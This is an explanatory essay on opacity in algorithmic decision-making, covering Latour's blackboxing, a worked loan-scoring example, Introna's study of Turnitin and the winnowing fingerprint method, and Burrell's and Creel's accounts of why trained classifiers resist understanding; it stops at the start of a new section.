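# The black-box problem in algorithmic decision-making: why opening a model reveals further opaque components

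## What a black box is, and the claim that opening one reveals more

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot see, or no longer question. People now commonly use the term to criticize automated decisions. Banks, welfare offices, employers and online platforms use software to score, rank and sort people, who often cannot find out how or why the software produced their result. Researchers call this opacity.

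Critics usually propose to open the box. A company might publish its code, a court might order a lender to disclose its formula, a city might let auditors examine its data, or an official might explain to a journalist how the office uses the results. The critics expect to find the answer inside, but a number of scholars of technology doubt it. These scholars claim that a person who opens a black box finds further things that are just as hard to see into.

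That claim is easy to state and harder to pin down, partly because "black box" has two senses, which writers on algorithms often mix.

### The engineer's sense and Latour's sense

In engineering, a black box is a system that an investigator cannot directly observe in full. W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), calls the study of such systems "Black Box theory" in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The investigator has to change what goes in, record what comes out, and infer what happens in between. Journalists apply the same method to software. Tow Center's *Reverse Engineering*, a guide to reporting on algorithms, points out that such a box "actually has two little openings", its input and its output, and that a reporter can vary the input and watch the output to form a theory of how the software works, without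 necessarily understanding the code.

In *Science in Action* (1987), Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and anthropologist of science, extends the engineer's term to established facts and machines. He explains that cyberneticians draw a little box in place of any machinery or set of commands that is too complex, and need to know only what enters and leaves it. His example is John Whittaker, a visiting computer scientist at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, who switched on an Eclipse computer one morning in October 1985 and ran a program that drew DNA as a double helix. Whittaker questioned neither the computer nor the helix. Yet in 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick, in Cambridge, could not say whether the molecule had two strands or three, and in 1980 a team of engineers in Massachusetts was struggling to keep a prototype of the same computer running for more than a few seconds. By 1985 both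 matters were settled, so the helix was an assumption built into thousands of lines of Whittaker's program, and the computer was ordinary office equipment.

The two things were black boxes for Whittaker because they worked and he had other worries. Nobody had hidden anything from him, and he could have taken the textbook or the user's manual off the shelf. In the glossary of *Pandora's Hope*, a later book, Latour (1999) calls this process blackboxing and defines it as the way scientific and technical work becomes invisible through its own success. He notes that, paradoxically, the better a technology works, the more obscure it gets.

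The two senses call for different remedies. Someone who faces an engineer's black box wants to look inside but cannot, so permission, skill or patient testing may help. Latour's black box stays shut because nobody thinks to look inside until a breakdown or dispute prompts someone to. A credit score can be a black box in both senses. The company that sells it keeps the formula from borrowers, and the loan officer who has used it for ten years no longer wonders how it works.

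### Devices inside devices

The idea that opening a black box reveals more boxes draws heavily on a few pages of *Pandora's Hope*. Latour asks the reader to imagine an overhead projector in a lecture. While it works, nobody thinks about it, and for practical purposes it has no parts. When it fails, repairmen gather to adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, and the audience remembers that the projector has many components, each with its own function. As the repair goes on, attention shifts from the projector to the group of people following a routine for replacing parts.

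He arranges this into seven steps. At first the elements are unrelated. Someone then takes an interest in them because an obstacle blocks the way to a goal, and the elements and the person together form a new goal. One element becomes a point that everyone has to pass through, and then the elements align. The assembly closes into a black box and finally shrinks to a single point that counts as one thing or as nothing. A crisis can reverse these steps for any assembly, and the history of how people put it together may then become visible again.

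Latour tells his readers to look around the room, count the black boxes and open them, and he says that each part they find "is itself a black box full of parts". He asks how many people would appear around each part if it broke, and how far back in time and away in space one would have to go to trace them all, to which forest for the wood and which quarry for the stone. He gives no answer and no rule for where to stop. Elsewhere in the chapter, he describes subprograms nested in one another, his term for the detours people make on the way to a goal, such as sharpening a stick before using it to reach for a banana. On this view, calling something "a technical point" means that a box will open briefly and then close so that the main business can resume.

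Latour also argues that action belongs to the whole association of people and things, never to one component. "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly," he writes, because a flight needs airports, ticket counters and air-traffic controllers as well as an aircraft. Even taking the aircraft apart completely would not show why it left for São Paulo at a certain hour.

Applying the argument about projectors to decisions about people requires some care. Latour's parts are opaque because everyone takes them for granted, and a repairman can open the next one whenever he needs to. Saying that the parts of a decision system stay unreadable even to someone who examines them is a stronger claim.

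### An invented loan refusal

The vocabulary of automated decisions is easiest to learn from a small example, invented here with numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A woman applies for a loan of 8,000 euros on her bank's website, and within seconds she sees that the bank has refused.

An algorithm is a set of defined steps that processes an input to produce an output, a definition close to the one in *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (Kitchin, 2014). The last step of the bank's algorithm approves the loan if the applicant's score is 60 or more and otherwise refuses it. Source code is the text in which a programmer writes such steps in a programming language. Another program then converts this text into instructions that the machine can execute.

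Even a step this simple contains a decision. Kitchin, a geographer, shows this with a count of Ireland's "ghost estates", the housing developments left unfinished or unoccupied after the 2008 crash. No ready-made algorithm for the count existed, so somebody first had to decide how many houses make an estate and how many of them must be empty. The rule became ten or more houses, with over half of them vacant or under construction. Neither number comes from the property database. Somebody also chose the bank's 60, perhaps to keep losses below a target, but the code records only the number and not the reason for it.

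Suppose the bank opens this much. The applicant learns that the cut-off is 60 and that her score was 53. She now wants to know where the 53 came from, and the answer is a model, which is a rule, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into a score, a class or a text. The bank's model is a single line:

Score = 5 + 0.5 × I + 2 × Y − 0.5 × D + 0.1 × B

Each letter stands for a feature, a property the model uses as input. I is monthly income in hundreds of euros (hers is 24), Y is years in the present job (3), D is the percentage of income spent on existing debts (20), and B is a score between 0 and 1,000 (hers is 400) that the bank buys from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records. The fixed numbers in the formula are the weights, which determine the output for any applicant. Here the output is 5 + 12 + 6 − 10 + 40 = 53.

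The weights came from training, and no bank employee picked them by hand. Training runs the records of past loans through the formula and gradually adjusts the weights until the scores match the loans' outcomes as closely as the formula allows. Each loan's recorded outcome, "repaid" or "defaulted", is its training label, which the model learns to predict.

The applicant can use the formula to check the bank's sum and work out what would have changed the decision. She was seven points short. She would have got the loan with a bureau score of 470, or by cutting her debt payments from 20 to 6 per cent of her income. She can also see that by far the largest item in her score is a number the bank did not calculate and cannot explain.

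The applicant then turns to the credit bureau. Suppose it opens its model too. The model has 300 features and many thousands of weights, and it combines the features at several stages, so the effect of one late telephone bill depends on everything else in the file. She can read every weight, but none of them means anything by itself, and reading them all does not tell her why she has 400 points and her sister has 650.

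The model's weights depend on the labels the bureau used to train it, which are the reported defaults of a million past borrowers. One lender reported a default after sixty days without payment and another after ninety. A customer who withheld an instalment because the washing machine was faulty also appears as a defaulter. People whom every lender turned away have no label, since they never had a loan to repay. The bureau's statisticians may not be able to tell which of the old defaults came from disputes over faulty goods.

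The remaining opacity is what a given person still cannot find out after a given opening, so it depends on the person as much as on the system. The bank's analyst understands the formula but not the bureau score. The bureau's statistician understands how the training procedure works but does not know why the bank set its cutoff at 60. The applicant may have all the documents but lack the mathematics to use them.

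### Three versions of the claim

The applicant ran into more than one kind of further obstacle, and writers who say that opening a black box reveals more boxes do not all mean the same kind.

The downward version is that the parts of a system have opaque parts of their own. The applicant went from the cut-off to the score, then to the bureau's score, and then to weights she could read but not understand. This version is the closest to Latour's projector. Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, follows Kitchin in describing an opened algorithmic system as a messy patchwork that calls on hundreds of other algorithms. Kitchin in turn draws on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, and adds that programmers build such systems partly from stock routines in code libraries and that probably no single programmer understands the whole of a large one. Using credit as his example, he writes that access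 to a rating agency's system might give an insight into its formula for assessing people, but not necessarily into its full logic or the choices that went into building it.

The sideways version concerns data and suppliers. The bureau's formula could be as simple as the bank's and still be unavailable, because the bureau is a separate company with its own contracts and trade secrets. The lenders who reported the defaults are separate companies too. An order to the bank to disclose everything it has would not require the bureau or the lenders to disclose anything. Kitchin's account also covers this version, noting that some of the people who build a system may have seen only the small segment that a client outsourced to them.

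In the outward version, the missing piece lies outside the software. A score of 53 leads to a refusal at this bank only because the bank made 60 the cutoff, linked that rule to its website and gave its branch staff no authority to depart from it. Latour compares this sort of arrangement to a speed bump, which keeps slowing drivers after the engineers who wanted slower traffic have gone home. Likewise, the manager who chose 60 may have left the bank years ago, but the rule still applies. Seaver takes the outward view furthest. In *Algorithms as culture*, he observes that calls for accountability treat algorithms as closed boxes to be opened. He proposes studying them instead as diffuse systems of people and technology, with methods that do not depend on getting "access" to anything in particular.

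The best-known statement of the general idea does not exactly fit any of the three. In *Was sind Algorithmuskulturen?*, Roberge and Seyfert (2017) note many experts' warning that disclosure would mean the end of the algorithms concerned. They think the matter becomes more complicated at this point, because there are many black boxes rather than one. They trace the different forms of opacity to particular relations among the many actors around an algorithm. They do not say that the boxes sit inside one another, as Latour does.

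The literature also cites Introna and Burrell for this idea, and each supports it with a different argument. In *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality* (2016), Introna argues that what code does depends on the flow of actions before and after it, so rules aimed only at the code miss the practice around it. His example is Turnitin, a program that compares student essays with stored texts. This argument bears mainly on the outward version, and it would hold even if anyone could read the code. Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by company secrecy, by readers' lack of technical training, and by differences in how machines and people process information. *The Black-Boxed Ideology of AWE*, a study of software that grades writing, draws on this distinction. The third kind of opacity bears on the downward version, and it is a problem even with a single box, since a reader can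 reach the bottom of the system and still not understand it.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, disputes the criticism that black-box software makes critical decisions inscrutable, and maintains that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Kitchin quotes Nick Montfort and colleagues making a similar point, that code works as it does for reasons and a person who looks for those reasons can find them. The two sides may partly be addressing different questions. Even if somebody could in principle trace each step of a program, it may be that nobody has traced them all, and the applicant might understand no more if somebody did.

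### Explanation, audit and contestation

People in law and policy often want to open a system for one of three purposes, and the claim affects each differently.

An explanation is an account of how or why a system reached its output. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that her bureau score was too low. That is enough if she wants to know which number to improve, but if she suspects a mistake, she learns only where to ask next. The downward version implies that every explanation stops at a component that the explainer names but does not explain. The practical difficulty is deciding which stopping points are acceptable.

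An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard, with or without access to its inside. An auditor can test whether the bank treats men and women with the same finances alike without seeing inside the system, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the replies. *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes Seaver's argument that audits of inputs and outputs treat the inside as unknowable and so help to establish the algorithm as a black box, though Seaver does not blame auditors for the secrecy they are responding to. The sideways version raises a more practical worry about scope, because an auditor with full access to the bank but none to the bureau would confirm that 53 is the correct sum and never learn about the faulty washing machine.

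Contestation means challenging a decision before someone who can change it. Kitchin reports the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's concern that hidden rules are impossible to contest, especially in systems that shape people's life chances. Kitchin himself thinks that algorithmic governance cannot be held to account without open scrutiny. In the loan case, scrutiny gets the applicant part of the way. Suppose she traces her low score to the disputed instalment. The bank replies that it cannot alter the bureau's records. The bureau replies that it refused no one a loan and only stores what lenders send it. The shop's finance company correctly confirms that she paid late. All three have answered honestly about their own part, but the refusal stands. A branch manager with the authority to set the score aside could hear her story and grant the loan, even if no one understood the bureau's model.

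## Turnitin: a text-matching program and the practice around it

By the time Introna wrote about Turnitin, 3,500 higher education institutions were using it to look for copied passages in student essays. In 2013 they sent it about 45 million texts. The company claimed to hold 45 billion web pages, 337 million student papers and 130 million academic works for comparison. A student whose essay goes through the program gets a percentage and a coloured report. Her position is much like that of the loan applicant with a score of 53, except that the student's percentage comes with links to the passages it is based on.

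Turnitin keeps its algorithm secret, so Introna could not read it. Instead, he studied algorithms that computer scientists had published for the same task, such as winnowing, and ran some preliminary tests to see how Turnitin seemed to behave. Engineers study a black box through tests like these, and the published algorithms also let him look inside a similar one. His account of Turnitin is an inference, and he does not claim that the program runs winnowing.

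### How winnowing finds a copied passage

Comparing an essay with hundreds of millions of documents, character by character, would take far too long. A fingerprinting program instead reduces each document to a small set of numbers and compares the sets. In *Winnowing*, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken set three requirements for such a method. It should ignore extra spaces, capitals and punctuation. It should not count very short matches, since every English essay contains the word "the". It should also still find copied text after a student reorders her paragraphs.

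Their worked example is the line "A do run run run, a do run run". The program first removes everything but the letters, leaving the 21-letter string adorunrunrunadorunrun. It then cuts the string into 17 overlapping groups of five letters, each starting one letter after the previous one. The first group is adoru and the second is dorun.

Next, a hash function turns each group into a number. This fixed calculation always gives the same number for the same group and, if well chosen, very rarely gives two different groups the same number. One version treats the letters as the digits of a single large number. Schleimer and colleagues made up small numbers for their example. The line repeats itself, so the seventeen groups include only ten different ones.

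| Group | Number | Place in the sequence | Kept as a fingerprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| adoru | 77 | 1st, 13th | no |
| dorun | 74 | 2nd, 14th | no |
| orunr | 42 | 3rd, 15th | no |
| runru | 17 | 4th, 7th, 16th | yes, all three |
| unrun | 98 | 5th, 8th, 17th | no |
| nrunr | 50 | 6th | no |
| nruna | 8 | 9th | yes |
| runad | 88 | 10th | no |
| unado | 67 | 11th | no |
| nador | 39 | 12th | yes |

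An index of every number would take up more room than the documents, so the program discards most of them. It slides a window, here four numbers wide, along the sequence and keeps the smallest number in each window as a fingerprint. If the smallest number appears twice, it keeps the rightmost one. The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the program keeps 17. That same 17 is the smallest number in the next two windows, so they add no new fingerprint. The fourth window holds 17, 98, 50 and 17, so the program keeps the second 17. After fourteen windows it has five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

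Suppose a student copies "run, a do run" into her essay. The copied letters, runadorun, give the numbers 88, 67, 39, 77 and 74. Two windows fit inside these five numbers, and 39 is the smallest in both, so 39 becomes a fingerprint of her essay whatever she writes around the phrase. Because 39 is also a fingerprint of the song, the program reports a match. If she writes "run, we do run" instead, the only five-letter group she shares with the song is dorun. Its number, 74, is not one of the song's fingerprints, so the program finds no match.

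With groups of k characters and windows of w numbers, the method is guaranteed to catch every shared run of at least w + k − 1 characters, which is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 in the example. A run of that length contains exactly w groups, enough to fill one window. The program chooses a number based only on what is in the window, so it picks the same number in both documents. It ignores any run shorter than k. It may or may not catch runs in between, depending on which numbers it kept.

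Simpler methods lack this guarantee. A program that kept every tenth number, for example, would fail if someone added one letter at the top of the page, because every group would shift by one place. Keeping only the numbers that divide evenly by some fixed number avoids this problem but can leave long gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no fingerprint.

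Winnowing also keeps only a small share of the numbers as fingerprints. When the window moves one place, the old and new windows together cover w + 1 numbers, and the program needs a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at either end. If the numbers are random, the chance of that is 2/(w + 1), or just under 2 per cent for a window of 100. On the web pages, with groups of 50 characters and windows of 100, the program kept 38.5 million of about 1.94 billion numbers, almost exactly the predicted share. At those settings the guarantee starts at 149 characters, roughly thirty English words without their spaces. Introna had no access to the corresponding settings in Turnitin.

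### What the matching rule catches and misses

A reader can follow winnowing from beginning to end in an afternoon. It looks for unbroken strings of characters, and none of its steps refers to plagiarism. Schleimer and colleagues report that false positives "appear to be non-existent" in MOSS, a service that uses fingerprints to check programming assignments. They define a miss as a shared string that the system failed to detect, so a false positive is presumably a reported match between strings that differ. By that standard, a properly referenced quotation is a correct match.

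Introna's more troubling conclusion from the same rule is that the program often separates skilful copiers from unskilful ones. It misses a copied passage if the writer breaks it up often enough and in the right places. A small change can be enough, and heavy editing can fail, depending on where the changes fall relative to the program's sample. Fluent writers can "write over" a copied passage until nothing matches. Many people writing in a second language lack the vocabulary and grammar to do that, and beginners in a discipline tend to keep longer pieces of their sources.

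He writes only that non-native writers "could" be flagged disproportionately, and he gives no figures for how often it happens. Still, the mechanism makes the effect plausible, and a university could test for it by having native and non-native writers rework the same copied passages and comparing the detection rates. Examining a published algorithm related to the secret program was enough to identify this possible effect, which counts in favour of opening such systems, even partially.

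The rule also misses essays that someone else wrote for the student. Introna found a website selling a ten-page undergraduate essay, delivered within three days, for 300 dollars. If the ghostwriter writes it from scratch, nothing in the database matches and the essay looks original. He notes that the trade is older than the software, and that a political scientist was already complaining about it in 1973.

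### One percentage, several readings

Turnitin reports its matches as a similarity index, the percentage of the essay that matches something in the database. The index is colour-coded: blue for no matching text, green for one matching word up to 24 per cent, yellow for 25 to 49, orange for 50 to 74, and red for 75 or more. Reading the colours like a traffic light can be misleading, because a high percentage is not always bad or a low one always good.

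Introna quotes a professor of political science who likes to see scores between 20 and 35 per cent. Footnotes and bibliographies match those in other papers, so to him a score in that range usually means a solid research paper. A very low score means the student cited little. His preferred range runs from green to yellow, and a student who worked hard to lower the score to blue would have made a worse impression on him. The highest score he had seen was 85 per cent. Turnitin had marked all of the first two pages in red, but the student had faithfully footnoted all of it. The professor decided that this student was probably not trying to deceive anyone and simply did not know how to use sources.

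Students do not have his experience. One asked on an internet forum whether a score of 57 per cent on a draft about the civil rights movement meant trouble. Another suspected that the reference list and the cover page had raised her score, and wondered whether she was panicking over nothing. Both could see their percentage but could not tell from it how their own tutor would read it, and seeing Turnitin's full source code would not have helped. This is remaining opacity of the outward kind, because what they could not see was a person's habit of judgment.

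The professor treated the number as a reason to read the paper, but others give it more weight. Introna reports that many tutors put every essay through Turnitin for fairness, because they know they would not normally spot a skilful copier. But skilful copiers are also the most likely to get past the program. He adds that disciplinary proceedings treat the originality report as settling the matter. A student in such a hearing has to persuade the panel that the report can be right about matching characters without proving plagiarism.

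### What a line of code does

Introna uses bubble sort, a short routine that beginners learn, to support his claim that what code does depends on the actions around it. The routine goes through a list of numbers, compares each with the next, swaps the two if they are out of order, and repeats until the list is sorted.

He then asks what line 8 of the program does. It compares two numbers, which it can do only because earlier steps put them there. The comparison determines whether the program swaps them, and the swaps sort the list. Somebody wants the list sorted for a further purpose, perhaps to give an award to whoever has the highest score. He compares this to music, where the melody lies in the sequence of notes and not in any single note.

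Someone who wants to say what is being done therefore has to cut the sequence somewhere. If they cut it at line 8, the code is comparing, but if they cut it at the prize-giving, an administrator is allocating money. The physicist and philosopher Karen Barad calls this an "agential cut", because where the observer cuts also determines who or what counts as acting. Introna thinks people can make the cut more or less anywhere.

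His view of transparency follows from this. He calls openness "certainly important", and points to earlier work in which he and Helen Nissenbaum showed how the logic of Google's search engine made some websites prominent and others nearly invisible. But openness risks placing too much agency "in" the algorithm. A critic who learned everything about Turnitin's matching rule might correct its effect on non-native writers and think the problem solved. The critic would have overlooked that students who work under the program year after year learn that a good text is one Turnitin does not flag.

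The bubble-sort example in Introna's article also gives a reason to read code closely, although he does not use it for that. The program should sort numbers from highest to lowest, but as printed it can stop one round too early. Given the list 1, 2, 3, it returns 2, 3, 1. Whenever the highest number starts at the end of the list, it finishes second. If an administrator used this program to allocate the award, the best candidate could lose it because of a single digit in line 3, and it would be reasonable to say that the fault was in the algorithm.

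### Governing by counting

Introna describes the practice around the program using the term "governmentality", from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. Foucault described governing as "the conduct of conduct", or acting on the way other people act. A government can do this by command or by measuring something about people, who then start to watch the measure and correct themselves. Governmentality is the study of how this second kind of governing works in detail, for example in prisons and clinics.

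Introna's account of Turnitin begins before the software, with people coming to see copied text as a problem of ownership. The standard early reference is the Roman poet Martial. Roman poets had mostly performed their work for patrons, and Introna cites a classicist's argument that charges of plagiarism made sense only once booksellers were selling poems as goods. He sees something similar in universities that charge high fees. Students exchange essays for credits and credits for a degree, then use the degree to get a job, so the essay becomes a kind of payment and the university wants to know that it is not counterfeit.

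Turnitin turns originality into a number, and people adjust to that number. Some universities let students see their report before the deadline so that they can make corrections. Students at other universities could check their own work with WriteCheck, a service Turnitin sold for 7.95 dollars a paper. The professor with the 20 to 35 per cent rule also showed his students their reports, which he said made them "partners in policing their own work". Tutors come under pressure too, since a batch of bad reports suggests that they set the wrong kind of assignment.

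The evidence for this part is thinner than for the matching rule. It consists largely of forum posts, a customer's testimonial on the company's website, one professor's remarks and other scholars' reflections. These show that some students watch the number and worry about it, but not how many do, or whether students now write differently from those who never encountered the program. Comparing courses that use Turnitin with similar ones that do not would be a better test.

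### Does the argument apply to everything?

The argument about line 8 applies to any program, including a pocket calculator's, and with small changes to a simple tool such as a stapler. Introna sees this and asks why anyone should then worry about algorithms in particular. He mentions two common answers, that people cannot easily inspect algorithms and that algorithms run without anyone's help, but says the more fundamental reason is their "performativity". He means that algorithms help to bring about the things they appear only to measure, as Turnitin does with originality. But he has just granted that this is true of every arrangement of people and things, so it cannot be what sets algorithms apart.

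He could give a more modest answer, that because software runs by itself, people can build it into routines more thoroughly than they can a written guideline, and then forget about it. This is a difference of degree, and it seems right. It also means that the article's findings about Turnitin are much more persuasive than its general theory of action.

The theory also includes no rule for where to stop. If every cut is more or less arbitrary, an inquiry into one student's 57 per cent could run back through the database, the fee system and the Roman book trade, though no appeals panel would go that far. A panel that suspects unfairness to non-native writers should look at the matching rule, and one deciding whether a footnoted passage counts as copying should ask the tutor. Introna shows that both questions involve a choice about where to look, but he doesn't explain how to make it.

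Well before Introna's article, the political theorist Langdon Winner made a harsher complaint about related research in "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty", a 1991 address to the Society for Philosophy and Technology. He criticized social constructivism, a school of research that explains technologies by the groups of people who shaped them and by how those groups settled their disputes. Winner thought that these scholars described in detail how a machine came to be but neglected its effects on people. He also thought that they overlooked decisions that never reach the agenda, and that they lacked a moral standpoint from which to oppose a technology.

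Aibar (1996) defends the school in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, arguing that its relativism is a rule of method. Under this rule, historians should not explain a machine's success by saying that it worked best, because people had to settle what "working" meant along the way. They need not find all machines equally acceptable. Aibar also doubts that weaker groups need scholars to tell them what is right, since these groups usually know their own interests but lack the practical means to press them. Research that shows non-engineers shaping a technology suggests that others could do the same at any stage, since people can always reopen a black box with enough work.

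That last condition matters a good deal. Aibar himself says that groups differ in power and resources, and a student with a hearing next week cannot put in the work. He also concedes that the field showed too little explicit concern with politics at the time, and agrees with Winner that it risked becoming purely academic unless this changed.

Introna writes at length about what Turnitin does to second-language writers, to anxious students and to tutors who stop trusting their own judgment, so Winner's charge about consequences does not apply to his study. Winner's charge about lacking a standpoint fits better. Introna states that he takes no normative view on plagiarism, and he ends by suggesting that the practices of governing may themselves need governing. He does not say whether a university should drop the program, raise its thresholds or forbid panels to rely on the percentage. His findings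 would support the last option, since they show that the percentage means little without a reader who knows the paper.

### A flag with no source behind it

The program described so far looks for copies. Since 2023 Turnitin has also offered a detector of AI-written text, which estimates how much of an essay came from a language model, the kind of program that produces text on request. Unlike the detector, the text-matching program links each passage it marks to a source. A student under suspicion can open the source, compare the two and show the panel her footnote, as the student with 85 per cent could have done.

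The detector cannot show her an original to compare with her sentence, because a language model can produce sentences that exist nowhere else. It has to rely on properties of the writing, which a person's writing may share. Both sides can check a shared run of 149 characters by eye, but a sentence may contain no reliable trace of whether a person or a program composed it.

Students cannot tell from a detector's error rate, or from the percentage on its report, whether their own essays were wrongly flagged. If a hypothetical detector wrongly flagged one honest essay in a hundred, and it checked 45 million honest essays, the number of texts Turnitin received in 2013, it would wrongly flag 450,000 of them. If the detector's code and weights were published, an expert could reproduce the percentage for any essay, but that would only confirm that the detector had worked as designed.

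A student who wants to contest the flag therefore has to bring evidence from outside the software, such as earlier drafts, reading notes, saved versions of her file, or an offer to discuss the essay in person. These show how she worked but don't explain why the detector flagged the essay. They can help her only if the university's rules allow the panel to weigh them against the percentage.

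## Burrell's two small classifiers: readable code, unreadable logic

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell tested whether publishing secret code, such as Turnitin's in Introna's study, would solve most of the problem. She chose two teaching examples with open code that a student can work through, one that reads handwritten digits and one that filters spam. Both are classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Burrell ran and altered them, and asked what a competent reader still could not understand.

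### Secrecy, illiteracy and mismatch

The remedy depends on which of Burrell's three forms of opacity stands in the way.

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company hides its code to stay ahead of competitors or to prevent cheating, since a spammer who knew which words a filter looks for could avoid them. The company can remedy this by publishing the code or, if it has good grounds for secrecy, by showing it to an independent auditor who keeps it confidential. Regulators may have to force it to do either.

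Another form of opacity is technical illiteracy. Most people cannot read code even when it is in front of them. Burrell's remedy for this is to educate the general public and the journalists who report on such systems.

The last form of opacity is a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning. A learning program adjusts the weights of a great many features at once, while people reason with a few meaningful ideas. Publishing the code and teaching people to read it do not remove this mismatch, because the engineers who wrote the code face it too. Burrell offers several partial remedies. An institution can keep machine learning out of some decisions, use fewer features, or test how a classifier treats different groups without trying to follow its logic. She emphasizes auditing a classifier's behavior more than auditing its code.

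### A network that reads digits

The digit reader is a neural network, a model built from many small units that each add up weighted inputs. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) introduces neural networks with the simplest kind, the perceptron of 1958, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Anyone can completely read a perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1 and each with a weight of 1. If the threshold is 1.5, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If the threshold is 0.5, it computes "or".

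A digit reader arranges such units in layers. Suppose each picture measures 20 by 20 pixels and the network has 25 units in its middle, or hidden, layer, a common size for a teaching exercise. Each hidden unit multiplies each of the 400 pixel values by its own weight for that pixel, adds up the products and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the 25 results. The network's answer is the digit whose unit has the highest value. The network has 400 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 10,250 weights, not counting a constant for each unit.

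Training sets the weights, as it did in the bank's formula. They start at random values, and over many rounds of labelled pictures, training repeatedly shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Each hidden unit has one weight per pixel, so a programmer can print its weights as a small picture. Burrell shows the hidden units this way, as boxes whose dark areas mark the parts of the image that a unit responds to. The boxes contain blotches that match no part of a digit that a person would name. A person might describe a 7 as a horizontal bar and a slanting stroke, but the network has no separate units for detecting bars and slants. The training procedure measures only whether the answers are right, so nothing in it pushes the network to divide the task as a teacher would.

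Kroll's point that somebody could trace every step holds here. At ten seconds per multiplication, a reader could check the arithmetic for one picture in about 28 hours. She would then know that the network had calculated a 7 correctly, but not which features of the drawing led to that result.

### Five words and a spam score

Spam filtering looks easier to understand because its features are words. The filter gives each word on its list a weight, adds up the weights of the listed words in a message, and compares the total with a threshold. The invented filter below has five words and marks a message as spam if the total is 1.0 or more.

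| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| dear | 0.3 |
| urgent | 0.9 |
| bank | 0.4 |
| transfer | 0.7 |
| meeting | −1.2 |

A stranger writes, "Dear friend, I need your urgent help with a bank transfer." The message scores 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 2.3 and goes to the spam folder. A choir treasurer writes, "Dear all, the bank needs an urgent signature for the transfer, please come to the meeting." The word "meeting" subtracts 1.2, but her message still scores 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1 and also goes to spam. If she changes "urgent" to "quick", the score drops to 0.2 and the message arrives. The stranger's message also scores 0.2 and arrives if it is reworded as "Dear friend, after our meeting I need quick help with a bank transfer."

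With five words, the treasurer can get a good explanation. The word "urgent" made the difference, and she can act on that. Now suppose the list has 2,000 words and a message contains 150 of them. Ninety have a weight of 0.03 and sixty have a weight of −0.025, so the total is 2.7 − 1.5 = 1.2, and the filter marks the message as spam. Deleting any six of the ninety leaves 1.02, which is still spam. Deleting any seven leaves 0.99, and the message gets through. There are about 7.5 billion ways to choose seven words from the ninety, and the message would have arrived without any one of these sets, so no set explains the result better than the others.

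Burrell compares the filter's word weights with the way a person recognizes an advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune and asks for help in moving it. The person recognizes the story, but the filter only adds up the weights of individual words, so it would give the same total if someone shuffled the message into nonsense. "This looks like a scam" may therefore describe an email accurately without explaining what the filter did. If a help desk gave this reason to the choir's treasurer, it would misdescribe both her email and the filter's calculation.

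### What reading the code leaves out

Burrell attributes the mismatch between readable code and unreadable logic to the way code and data interact during training. A programmer can write clear code, and a person can understand what a large collection of emails contains, but training produces a decision rule that appears in neither the code nor the emails.

Suppose a pharmacy and a school train the same spam filter on their own mail. The pharmacy's filter might give the word "prescription" a weight of −0.8, because customers use it every day, while the school's might give it 0.6, because only pill sellers use it. An auditor who compared the two programs line by line would find them identical, because the code specifies how to train a filter but doesn't contain the resulting weights. To audit the trained classifier, she needs its weights, or at least permission to run it on messages she chooses,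 and to find out why the weights differ, she needs the mail.

Even the code and the data may not determine the result. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) treat training as a process in which a small difference in the random starting weights can grow until the network ends up with quite different ones. They distinguish not knowing what patterns a trained network has picked up from not knowing how training produced them. Researchers with full access still have the second problem. One puzzle is "grokking", in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begins to get new ones right.

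### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel, a philosopher of science, asks what prevents skilled people from understanding a system they built themselves, which is the problem Burrell's mismatch describes. She sets aside secrecy and users' lack of training, and distinguishes three things the builders might know. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine.

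Creel's examples show that a person can have one kind of transparency without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, made the same calculation with two standard software packages. They knew what the packages were supposed to compute, but the results differed, and comparing them exposed coding errors that other cosmologists had missed. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Even if the algorithm and code are faultless, people can detect this only by examining the hardware and the run. Creel also puts under run transparency the risk scores that some American courts use to predict reoffending. If the police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, counting past arrests biases the score, and a defendant cannot find that bias in the formula.

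For a small neural network, Creel grants that an observer can trace how each unit responds to a new image. The observer still does not know how the learned rule produces the classification, so functional transparency is missing. In a footnote she adds that a learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it, and that her term covers both. This footnote matters more for Burrell's classifiers than the main distinction does, because a student who has finished the exercise knows the learning algorithm thoroughly but hardly knows the learned one. An official who says that his agency "knows the algorithm" could mean either.

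Systems built without machine learning can also be opaque to experts. Creel cites climate models, an example from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. Scientists assemble these models over many years from separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and programmers add patches with no basis in theory to make the parts work together. People wrote every line, but nobody may be able to explain why the whole model performs well in one respect and badly in another.

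### Following a whole model and understanding its parts

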